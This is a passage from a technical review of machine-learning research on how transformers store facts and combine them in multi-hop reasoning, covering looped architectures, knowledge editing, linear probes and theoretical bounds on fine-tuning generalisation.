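where $h^{(5)}$ and $h^{(8)}$ are the states after layers 5 and 8 at the last relation in the question. For single facts, the fit was almost perfect. By layer 5 the model has already found 1964, and the remaining layers only translate it into an output. For two-hop questions the fit was clearly worse, because the upper layers still have to fetch Michelle from the earlier position and look up her birth year.

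Blocking attention gave more direct evidence. When the researchers stopped layers 6 to 8 from reading the earlier position, accuracy on single facts hardly changed, but accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Blocking the lower layers had the opposite effect. Training on a single fact therefore barely trains the upper layers to look that fact up.

### Training the upper layers, or using the lower ones twice

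If this diagnosis is right, teaching the isolated facts to the upper layers should fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues collected the layer-5 states that represent each entity and relation in the two-hop training questions. For each isolated fact, they fed the states for its entity and relation directly into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the answer, alternating this with ordinary training to prevent forgetting. The model was never trained on two-hop questions about isolated facts, yet its accuracy on both failing sets rose substantially. This took 7,750 steps and less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training.

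In a variation, the researchers fed the upper layers the ordinary input vectors of entities and relations instead of layer-5 states. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was isolated. It rose to just 4% when both facts were isolated, and fell from over 80% to 6% when only the first was. The extra training had apparently changed which representations of the bridge entity the upper layers could use. This may also be why Balesni and colleagues gained nothing by training Llama's upper layers on the second facts, since those layers learned about Hay from Hay's written name and not from "Russ's spouse".

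The other remedy is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once. If $f$ is a block of layers and $h_0$ the input, an ordinary model with two blocks computes $f_2(f_1(h_0))$, while a looped one computes $f(f(h_0))$. A fact stored in $f$ is therefore available for both hops without a second copy. Wang and colleagues had already found in 2024 that this lets a model combine isolated facts, though only after much longer training. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two kinds of model, and on natural-language facts about real people from Wikidata.

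| Model and data | Both practised | First isolated | Second isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-style, symbols | 100% | over 80% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Looped GPT-style, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Looped Llama-style, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| Looped GPT-style, real facts | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Looped Llama-style, real facts | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

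The looped scores may come from models deeper than the ordinary one. In an appendix, the eight-layer looped model scores about 60% when both facts are isolated, and deeper looped models score higher.

The results on real facts are encouraging, but there is no ordinary model to compare them with. Some correct answers could be guesses, since one answer could be correct for up to 20% of the questions that share two relations. The researchers also chose a very dense part of Wikidata, built around 100 well-connected people, because grokking needs many two-hop questions per fact. They trained on 7.2 such questions per fact, whereas the facts behind 2WikiMultihopQA, a standard benchmark, allow only about 0.5.

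*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) confirms the basic result on a graph of the same size. A four-layer block used twice learned to combine isolated facts, while an ordinary eight-layer model, which does the same amount of computation, never did. Using the block four times instead of twice cut the training needed from about 7,000 passes through the data to 2,000.

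### When looping is not enough

Looping makes the second fact available, but the second pass still has to recognise the bridge entity from the first pass's output instead of a clean input vector. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) isolated this problem in *DiscoLoop* with a harder test. They built two graphs of 500 entities that shared relations but no entities, and trained on two-hop questions from the first graph only. A looped model scored 71.1% on new combinations in the first graph and 8.3% in the second.

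The bridge entity wasn't missing. After the first pass, the model's output layer gave it a probability of almost 1 in both graphs. But the state had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the entity's input vector (1 would mean the same direction). Without any retraining, Fu and colleagues mixed the two between the passes:

$$h\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,e(\hat b),$$

where $\hat b$ is the entity that the state predicts and $e(\hat b)$ is its normalised input vector. At $\alpha=0.1$, accuracy in the second graph rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about 0.5, accuracy in both graphs approached 100%.

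This is strong evidence for the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspected between an entity as an output and the same entity as an input. The intervention does inside the model what a chain of thought does in writing. However, the plain looped model may have scored low partly because its training included only two combinations per fact in the first graph.

Fu and colleagues derived an architecture called DiscoLoop from this. It adds a similar signal after each pass, averaged over the tokens that the state predicts. DiscoLoop reached nearly 100% on both graphs, and about 95% on the second when they wrote the facts in simple English. When they pretrained versions with 440 million weights on ordinary text, DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, against 49.3 for a plain looped model, but these benchmarks don't test isolated facts.

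### Changing the training text instead

An ordinary transformer can also learn to use isolated facts if the training data presents them differently. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) also trained the model on every single-hop fact in a second format, with a meaningless filler token in front. The filler shifts the entity to the position where the bridge entity forms in a two-hop question, and shifts the relation to the position of the second relation. This added no new combinations to the training data. On a small graph with 200 entities and 20 relations, the model eventually answered all the questions about isolated facts correctly, compared with almost none without the extra format.

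The model failed on isolated facts when only those facts appeared with the filler token, and it failed on practised facts too when it had no two-hop questions to train on. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts link the filler-token format to the skill of combining facts, which then extends to isolated facts in the same format. They didn't trace this inside the model, so it is unclear whether the filler token leads the upper layers to store a second copy of the facts. On the full graph of 2,000 entities, accuracy on isolated facts had begun to rise but was still incomplete when training ended.

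Another possible change is to add identity statements, which map each bridge entity to itself, like those Ma and colleagues used against the reversal curse. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that a simplified model needs such statements to answer two-hop questions. But when Venuto and Venuto used them in place of two-hop training, accuracy stayed at zero. Their graph had 20 possible second relations, while the earlier experiments in which identity statements worked had only one.

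Adding more text of the usual kind doesn't seem to help either. Karmim and colleagues used biographies that gave each invented person one friend and one enemy, and tried nine ways of adding combined facts about some of the people. The best raised accuracy to 76% on two-hop questions about people who had appeared in combined facts but not in the fine-tuning questions. None of the nine helped with people who had not appeared in combined facts. This was the hardest version of the test, because these people's friends and enemies had not appeared in combined facts either, so the model had seen the facts for both hops only separately. Text that always named the bridge entity did not raise accuracy on its own, even for people who appeared in it.

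### Editing a fact that the model can combine

In all these experiments, the models learn the facts during the original training. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) tests the effect of changing a fact afterwards. It compares four models on the 2,000-entity graph, each with an effective depth of 12 layers. One is an ordinary transformer, and another is a looped transformer that uses three layers four times. The other two add a shared memory of 128 small feed-forward networks, with a router that picks two of them for each token. These models read the memory three times while computing an answer.

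Niu edited a first-hop fact, for instance by giving Barack a different wife whose birth year the model already knew. The edit was similar to ROME's. It added a vector in the direction

$$d=\frac{u(\text{new})-u(\text{old})}{\lVert u(\text{new})-u(\text{old})\rVert},$$

where $u$ is the vector that the output layer uses for each name. In the memory models, this changed one row of one small network. In the others, it changed a few columns of an ordinary feed-forward matrix. Niu then asked the two-hop question and counted it as correct only if the model gave the new wife's birth year. The scores cover questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, and only edits that changed the direct answer.

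| Model | Learned to combine isolated facts | Edits that carried over, average | Range over five training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 1.4% | 0–3.3% |
| Looped | Yes | 12.9% | 3.9–29.7% |
| Ordinary with memory | Yes | 81.0% | 71.3–95.5% |
| Looped with memory | Yes | 86.3% | 77.8–91.9% |

The second column uses a low threshold, since Niu counted a model as having learned to combine isolated facts once its accuracy passed 10%. Still, the looped model's results show that an edit may not propagate even when a model can combine facts. Every edit to the looped and ordinary models changed the direct answer, so failed edits can't explain the gap. The edits that carried over did little damage elsewhere. In the looped model with memory, about 1.5% of unrelated facts changed, although facts stored in the same small network changed more often if their internal states were similar.

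According to Niu, an edit propagates if it changes a place that the model reads again when it answers the two-hop question. The looped model with memory has such places, since for every fact tested, the small network that supplied the fact in a direct question also supplied it as a second hop. Edits can propagate without loops, because the ordinary model with memory did about as well. The ordinary model without memory may have failed because it had memorised the whole answer to each two-hop question, in which case changing the first fact would not affect that answer.

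The looped model's result is harder to explain, because this model also uses the same weights several times. The edit may have changed only the name the model outputs, and not the bridge entity that later passes use. The vector $d$ comes from the output layer, so this would be the same confusion of answers with entities that *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* describes. Niu studied where facts are stored in much more detail for the looped model with memory than for the plain looped one, and leaves a wider search for editing sites to future work. A better edit might therefore work in looped models as well.

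With a coarser memory of 13 networks instead of 128, 78% of edits still carried over, so the result doesn't depend on storing each fact almost separately.

### How far the analogy goes

These experiments hold out individual facts but include every relation in training. Zhang and colleagues' training data has 200 relations and 273,600 two-hop questions, so each relation is the second hop in about 1,400 of them. The model is trained on many questions whose second hop is a birth year, but none that require Michelle's. In PropMEND's tests, by contrast, the unseen relations were absent from the hypernetwork's training, so the small-model experiments can't show whether a new relation is harder than a new entity.

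The isolated facts also differ from injected ones in when and how long the model trains on them. The small models train on isolated facts from the start, along with the rest of the data, often for hundreds of thousands of steps. Injected facts are added after the model has been trained and usually get far less training.

The models are tiny, mostly with eight or twelve layers, and each entity appears in a few dozen facts at most. Large pretrained models may store copies of a fact at more depths. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-7B on new facts, it could use them as second hops, as long as its late layers could change. This suggests that large models do not fail as completely as small ones, although their layers seem to be divided in the same way. Biran and colleagues, cited by Venuto and Venuto, corrected up to 66% of failed two-hop answers in pretrained models by copying a state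 from a later layer back into an earlier one.

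## Theory and measurements of which facts support new ones

A new fact usually has consequences only in combination with older ones, so how far it generalises should also depend on how the model stores those older facts. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call a fact active if a model can build on it when it learns something new, and inert if the model can recall it but can't build on it in a given task.

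### From Paris to Munich

To tell active facts from inert ones, Mehri and Schütze took relations that models had already learned, such as the one between a place and its continent, and replaced the answers with random words. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on the new labels for some places, written as facts about a novel (for example, that the emblem of Italy shows the crab). The training text never mentioned continents. They then tested whether the model chose the crab for Munich, which had no label in the training text.

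The labels are arbitrary, so the model can answer correctly about Munich only by using information it already had about the city. Each training fact appeared in four wordings, and the test used a fifth. Every model learned its training labels perfectly, so a wrong answer about Munich doesn't mean the model failed to store the injected facts.

This differs from a two-hop question, whose answer follows with certainty from the two facts. Here the model has to infer a rule from examples, and nothing guarantees that Munich has the same emblem as Paris. Mehri and Schütze call this kind of inference statistical generalisation. In another of their examples, a model reads that Mary grew up in France and went to French schools, and infers that she is a native speaker of French.

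They expected the result to depend on linear readability, meaning how well a simple linear classifier can read the old answer from the model's internal state before any fine-tuning. For Paris, the model reads "Paris is located in", and $h$ is its state at "Paris" in one layer. They reduce $h$ to 16 numbers,

$$z_k=\frac{v_k^{T}(h-\mu)}{\sigma_k},\qquad k=1,\dots,16,$$

where $\mu$ is the average state, $v_k$ is one of the 16 directions in which the states vary most, and $\sigma_k$ is the spread along that direction. The classifier, or probe, then computes

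$$\text{softmax}(Wz+b),$$

which gives a probability for each continent. It can only weight the 16 numbers and add them up. Mehri and Schütze fit $W$ and $b$ on other places and check whether "Europe" comes out on top for Paris. A relation's readability is the probe's accuracy on subjects it was not fitted on, minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

They tested 70 relations on each of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. The table shows how well each measure predicted which relations would generalise to held-out subjects. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The ranges cover the 11 models.

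| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy on held-out subjects |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, with all four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall of the old relation | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four controls are recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of pretraining text. On one model, Mehri and Schütze also replaced the animals with thirteen other kinds of word, and the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

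The models' mistakes also support this. If a model gives Munich the label "zebra", it has in effect placed the city in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 wrong labels back into answers in this way and compared them with several possible explanations, splitting the credit when more than one fitted. The probe's top three answers received 21.5% of the credit, against 8.8% after shuffling the errors between subjects. The original model's top three answers received 11.5%, against 7.3% after shuffling. The probe therefore explains some of the mistakes, but far from all.

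The evidence is correlational, because nobody made a relation more readable and then checked whether it generalised better. The probe and the fine-tuned model also have very similar tasks, since both learn from the same places how to sort other places into the same groups, so well-separated groups will help both. Recall predicts generalisation less well, which is still informative because it means that a correct answer about Munich's continent doesn't guarantee that the model can build on it. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar in their synthetic biographies, where models could answer questions about a fact when a probe could read it from the person's name.

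Munich is a new subject under a relation the model was trained on. Every label had at least four training subjects, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with a relation the model has no examples of.

### Parts that store a fact and parts that use it

The probe doesn't show which parts of a network derive a fact's consequences. Feng and colleagues looked for these parts in OLMo-7B after teaching it where invented people live. They treat this as a communication problem, in which fine-tuning has to store "John Doe lives in Tokyo" in the weights in a form the rest of the network can read, although the training text doesn't show how the fact will be used.

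They divide the parts involved into three groups:

- Informative components store the new fact as changes to their weights.
- Upstream components turn the question into an input that retrieves the fact.
- Downstream components turn the retrieved fact into its consequence.

When the model completes "The people in the city John Doe is from speak", upstream components represent John Doe, informative components map John Doe to Tokyo, and downstream components map Tokyo to Japanese. Feng and colleagues call these three groups of components, taken together, extractive structures. Fine-tuning doesn't need to change the upstream and downstream components much, because they come from pretraining.

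A component here is a feed-forward part or an attention head at one layer and one token. Let $R$ be the log-probability of the right answer in the original model. The informative score of a component $C$ is

$$I_C=R[W_C\leftarrow W'_C]-R,$$

which is the improvement when only this component receives its fine-tuned weights $W'_C$. The downstream score is

$$D_C=R[y_C\leftarrow f_C(z'_C,W_C)]-R.$$

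Here $y_C$ is the component's output when it keeps its old weights $W_C$ but receives the input $z'_C$ from the fine-tuned model. A high score means the component can use the new fact without having changed. The upstream score measures how much more the later layers rely on a component's output once they have their fine-tuned weights. Feng and colleagues used linear approximations of all three scores because testing every component separately would take too long.

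For facts like John Doe's home, the informative components were mainly feed-forward parts in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of his name, and the downstream components were in the late layers, at the last token of the question. The roles changed when the new fact was the second hop. If the model learns that John Doe is mayor of London and the question mentions Tower Bridge, the early and middle layers at "Tower Bridge" act as upstream components that retrieve London, and the late layers store the new fact.

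Ordinary fine-tuning writes a fact in both places, but unevenly. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers and then reset some of them to their original weights. Resetting the first 24 layers moved the right city from first place to an average rank of 5.1 among 20 options (where 0 is the top rank). Resetting the last 8 didn't change the city's rank, but it did impair second-hop facts. The model could still name the new mayor of London, but the average rank of the right answer to the Tower Bridge question worsened from 1.8 to 6.3.

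This framework also explains why the order of the training data mattered in the experiment with cities and animals. If the weights already link John Doe to Tokyo, the model can learn a downstream step that maps Tokyo to the tiger, which also works for other people. If the model is trained on the consequence first, it has no stored city to map from and can only memorise the link between John Doe and the tiger.

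The account is incomplete, however. Models that saw all the consequences first still generalised a little, and Feng and colleagues attribute this to a mechanism they haven't identified. The components that changed when the model learned to convert cities into animals matched the downstream components only weakly, with a squared correlation of 0.10 for feed-forward parts and 0.07 for attention heads. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2-7B showed the same effects, but more weakly. At about three times the best learning rate, OLMo-7B still learned the facts but was much worse at inferring their consequences.

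### True and false conclusions from the same tendency

Researchers often call this kind of inference out-of-context reasoning, because the model draws conclusions from facts in its weights instead of its prompt. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that it produces false conclusions as readily as true ones. For example, if the people in the training text who live in Raul's country all speak French, the model infers that Raul does too, but it also infers that he writes code in Java if they all do.

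They tested this on five models with invented people. Each test paired five facts with five consequences, such as five cities with five languages. The training text gave everyone's city but the language of only 20% of the people, and the researchers then asked the models for the remaining languages. A second version of this test matched the cities with the wrong languages, so that people in Paris might speak Japanese. The other three tests used pairings with no basis in reality. The scores are the average rank of the expected answer among all ten facts and consequences, where 0 is best.

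| Model | City and true language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

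Random guessing among ten options would give an average rank of 4.5. A model that had learned only that the answer should be a colour would score 2.0. Half of the twenty scores for made-up pairings are below 1, so the models learned many of these links from a few people. But three scores are above 2.0 and several others are not far below it, so the effect is less uniform than Huang and colleagues suggest.

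The models may also have scored near-perfectly on true languages because they already knew which language people speak in Paris. Feng and colleagues' models could infer which language new people speak without any examples.

"Hallucination" is a debatable word for the false conclusions. Feng and colleagues counted it as a success when their model learned that people linked to Tokyo go with tigers, which is just as arbitrary. Raul's text contained no exceptions either, so Java is a reasonable guess from the evidence the model had. The practical risk is an accidental pattern in the text used to inject facts. If every employee of an invented company happens to be Spanish, the model may conclude that the next one is too.

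### Why separate matrices matter

Huang and colleagues explain the tendency with a one-layer transformer that has attention but no feed-forward part. For a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, the model gives each answer $a$ the score

$$M(a,s)+M(a,r),\qquad M=W_OW_V^{T}.$$

The value matrix $W_V$ determines what information attention reads from a token, and the output matrix $W_O$ determines how that information affects the prediction. Real transformers train the two matrices separately, but theorists often merge them into one matrix $M$ to simplify the analysis. The merged model can represent the same functions, yet training leads it to a different solution.

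A small example shows why. Suppose Alice and Raul both live in Paris, and the text says that Alice speaks French but doesn't mention Raul's language. Leave out the relations, and let the columns stand for Alice and Raul and the rows for "Paris" and "French":

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&x\end{pmatrix}.$$

The training text doesn't determine $x$, the link between Raul and French. Gradient descent on a merged matrix favours the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). This norm is $\sqrt{3+x^2}$ here, which is smallest at $x=0$, so the model learns nothing about Raul's language. With separate matrices, gradient descent favours the smallest nuclear norm, the same quantity as in Ma and colleagues' theory of the reversal curse. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 at $x=0$ and 2 at $x=1$, so the model learns the link between Raul and French.

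The general result concerns the margin, which is the right answer's score minus that of a wrong answer. Suppose training has made every margin on the training data at least 1. For a consequence that the text left out, the margin is then at least

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\,1\right\},$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ is the number of people in each city whose language the text gives, and $m_{\text{test}}$ is the number whose language it leaves out. If the text gives one language in five, the bound is $\sqrt{1/4}=0.5$, so the right language still wins. With a merged matrix, the margin over the other languages is exactly 0. Huang and colleagues confirmed the difference in a simulation with 80 subjects in 20 groups of four, where the training data included the consequence for one subject per group. Both models fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one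 with separate matrices got the other subjects right.

The proof assumes that the model always attends equally to the subject and the relation, and that every city has the same number of people and its own language. It also assumes that training finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. Huang and colleagues prove the slightly weaker result that the direction of training approaches a point that satisfies the standard conditions for a minimum.

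This model answers the question about Raul's language without looking up Paris. It learns that people with the same city tend to have the same language, a shortcut that needs only one layer. The theory therefore explains how a model can reach a consequence without two look-ups in sequence, which avoids the layer mismatch that stops small transformers from using an isolated fact as a second hop. It doesn't explain how a model performs those look-ups when no shortcut exists.

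### How much fine-tuning has to cover

A model can also fail to answer questions about a fact it has stored, because it was never trained on that kind of question. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, worked out how many practice questions it takes to fix this. Their one-layer model has attention and a feed-forward part. It first trains on statements that link a subject to an answer through one of many equivalent wordings, such as "was born in", "comes from" and "is a native of". It then trains on questions, which contain the subject and a marker for the question format but none of these wordings.

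In pretraining, the model learns to predict the answer from both the subject and the wording of the statement, but a question lacks that wording. Fine-tuning makes the question marker activate the internal features of the wordings, which Xu and Chen call relation-template directions. Once the marker activates enough of these features, the model can answer questions about people who were never in a fine-tuning question. Fine-tuning can therefore skip most subjects, as long as the facts it includes cover the wordings.

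Let $F$ be the number of facts in the practice questions, $K$ the number of wordings in which each of those facts appeared in pretraining, and $N_R$ the total number of wordings. If $F\geq C_1N_R$ for some constant $C_1$, the error rate on all other facts is at most

$$N_R\exp\left(-\frac{FK^2}{2N_R^2}\right).$$

With ten wordings in total and one per fact, this bound falls below 100% only with more than about 460 practice facts. With five wordings per fact, about 19 are enough. These numbers ignore the unknown constant, but the bound clearly depends strongly on how many wordings each fact has. Training with low-rank updates, a simplified form of LoRA, has a stricter condition, $F\geq C_2\,m\,N_R^2$, where $m$ is the width of the feed-forward part.

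If coverage is too low, with $FK/N_R\leq C_3$, the error rate stays above a fixed level however well the model has stored the facts. Xu and Chen describe this as a simple model of hallucination. The theory makes no prediction for the wide range between the two conditions. Very long fine-tuning can also do harm, because the model may start to predict particular answers from the question marker alone, regardless of the subject.

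The proof depends on strong simplifications. All tokens have orthogonal vectors, the second half of the feed-forward part is fixed, and the model has no information about word order. The proof also assumes only one underlying relation, so its condition is about covering different wordings of "born in" and does not address adding a second relation such as "works for".

Experiments support the general trends. Xu and Chen trained GPT-2 on statements about films and their directors, and its accuracy on films outside the practice questions rose with the number of practice questions and the number of wordings. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions about capitals, it answered 26.4% of the test questions correctly after training on places with many Wikipedia page views, and 20.9% after training on places with few.

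Page views are only a rough substitute for the number of wordings, and the second result has another possible explanation. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on little-known facts makes models less accurate in general, even if all the facts were in their pretraining text. In its theory, such training can teach a model to ignore the subject's name and give a generic, plausible answer, even for facts it has stored well.

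### Learning a new way to reach old facts

Training on some subjects can also teach a model a new way to retrieve facts about all of them. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, studied prompts such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the next word should be "Greece". The model has to infer from the examples that each landmark is paired with its country before it can retrieve the right fact.

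They trained a two-layer transformer on artificial text about 256 subjects with eight attributes each. One attribute could stand for a landmark's country and another for the year it was built. A long string of filler tokens preceded each attribute, and its statistical pattern indicated which kind of attribute would follow. The model learned these facts well but scored almost zero when the prompt contained only pairs like those above. After fine-tuning on such prompts for half of the subjects, it also answered correctly for the other half. Fine-tuning on a slightly different format, with one to five filler tokens between subject and attribute, worked as well.

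Vasudeva and colleagues conclude that in fine-tuning the model learned a new access mechanism, a way of telling from the examples which kind of attribute to retrieve, and no new facts about the subjects. A simplified one-layer model, in which one attention head stores each subject's attributes and another selects the kind of attribute, supports this. In their construction for the new format, the first head's stored facts stay the same, while the second head changes to recognise a kind of attribute from examples. When they trained a model of this type, its heads behaved much as the theory predicted.

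For this construction to work fully, the model must see training examples for every country that can be an answer, but not for every landmark. In the experiments, accuracy on held-out subjects rose with the number of different attributes in the fine-tuning data.

Pretraining also affected generalisation. A one-layer model pretrained on 256 subjects did better on held-out subjects than one pretrained on 2,048, when both were fine-tuned on the same number of subjects. Both could recall all their facts, but the first model's heads matched the theory's division of labour more closely. This agrees with Mehri and Schütze's result that recall alone doesn't determine what a model can build on a fact.

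### New entities and new relations

These studies all test new people, places or landmarks, and none holds out a relation. Their theories do suggest why a new relation could be harder.

A model can apply what it has learned about Paris to Munich, even when Munich is new to the training data, because it already represents the two cities similarly. This doesn't work for a new arbitrary relation. For example, learning which animal stands for each continent doesn't help a model predict which flower stands for each climate. In Huang and colleagues' formula, a consequence that the text never gives for anyone has $m_{\text{train}}=0$, so the guaranteed margin is 0. In Vasudeva and colleagues' construction, a new landmark requires no further change, but the model has no mechanism for accessing a kind of attribute that was missing from fine-tuning.

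These arguments predict a much sharper difference between unseen entities and unseen relations than the tests of PropMEND found. On Qwen, PropMEND's larger version did about equally well on both. None of the theories includes a hypernetwork, and the likely reason for this result is that only the hypernetwork lacked examples of the unseen relations, while the language model had already learned facts such as each country's main religion.

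Feng and colleagues' framework is easier to apply. If the hypernetwork writes "Greece" into the weights in a form that the downstream components can use, they should supply the religion as easily as the currency, and unseen relations should be no harder than practised ones. If it instead writes in the answer to each practised question, the model should fail completely on unseen relations. PropMEND's partial success could come from a mixture of the two. For unseen entities, the question is whether an edit learned on stories about Greece also works for Portugal. It might, to the extent that the model represents the two countries similarly, but nobody seems to have measured this.

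The theories also don't explain why PropMEND gains so little when both the entity and the relation are unseen, or why a model stores some relations in a readable form but not others. Mehri and Schütze's probe could help explain at least part of this. Researchers could use it to measure the linear readability of every relation in Controlled RippleEdit and check whether PropMEND does better on the more readable ones. They would need more held-out relations than the seven in the current test.
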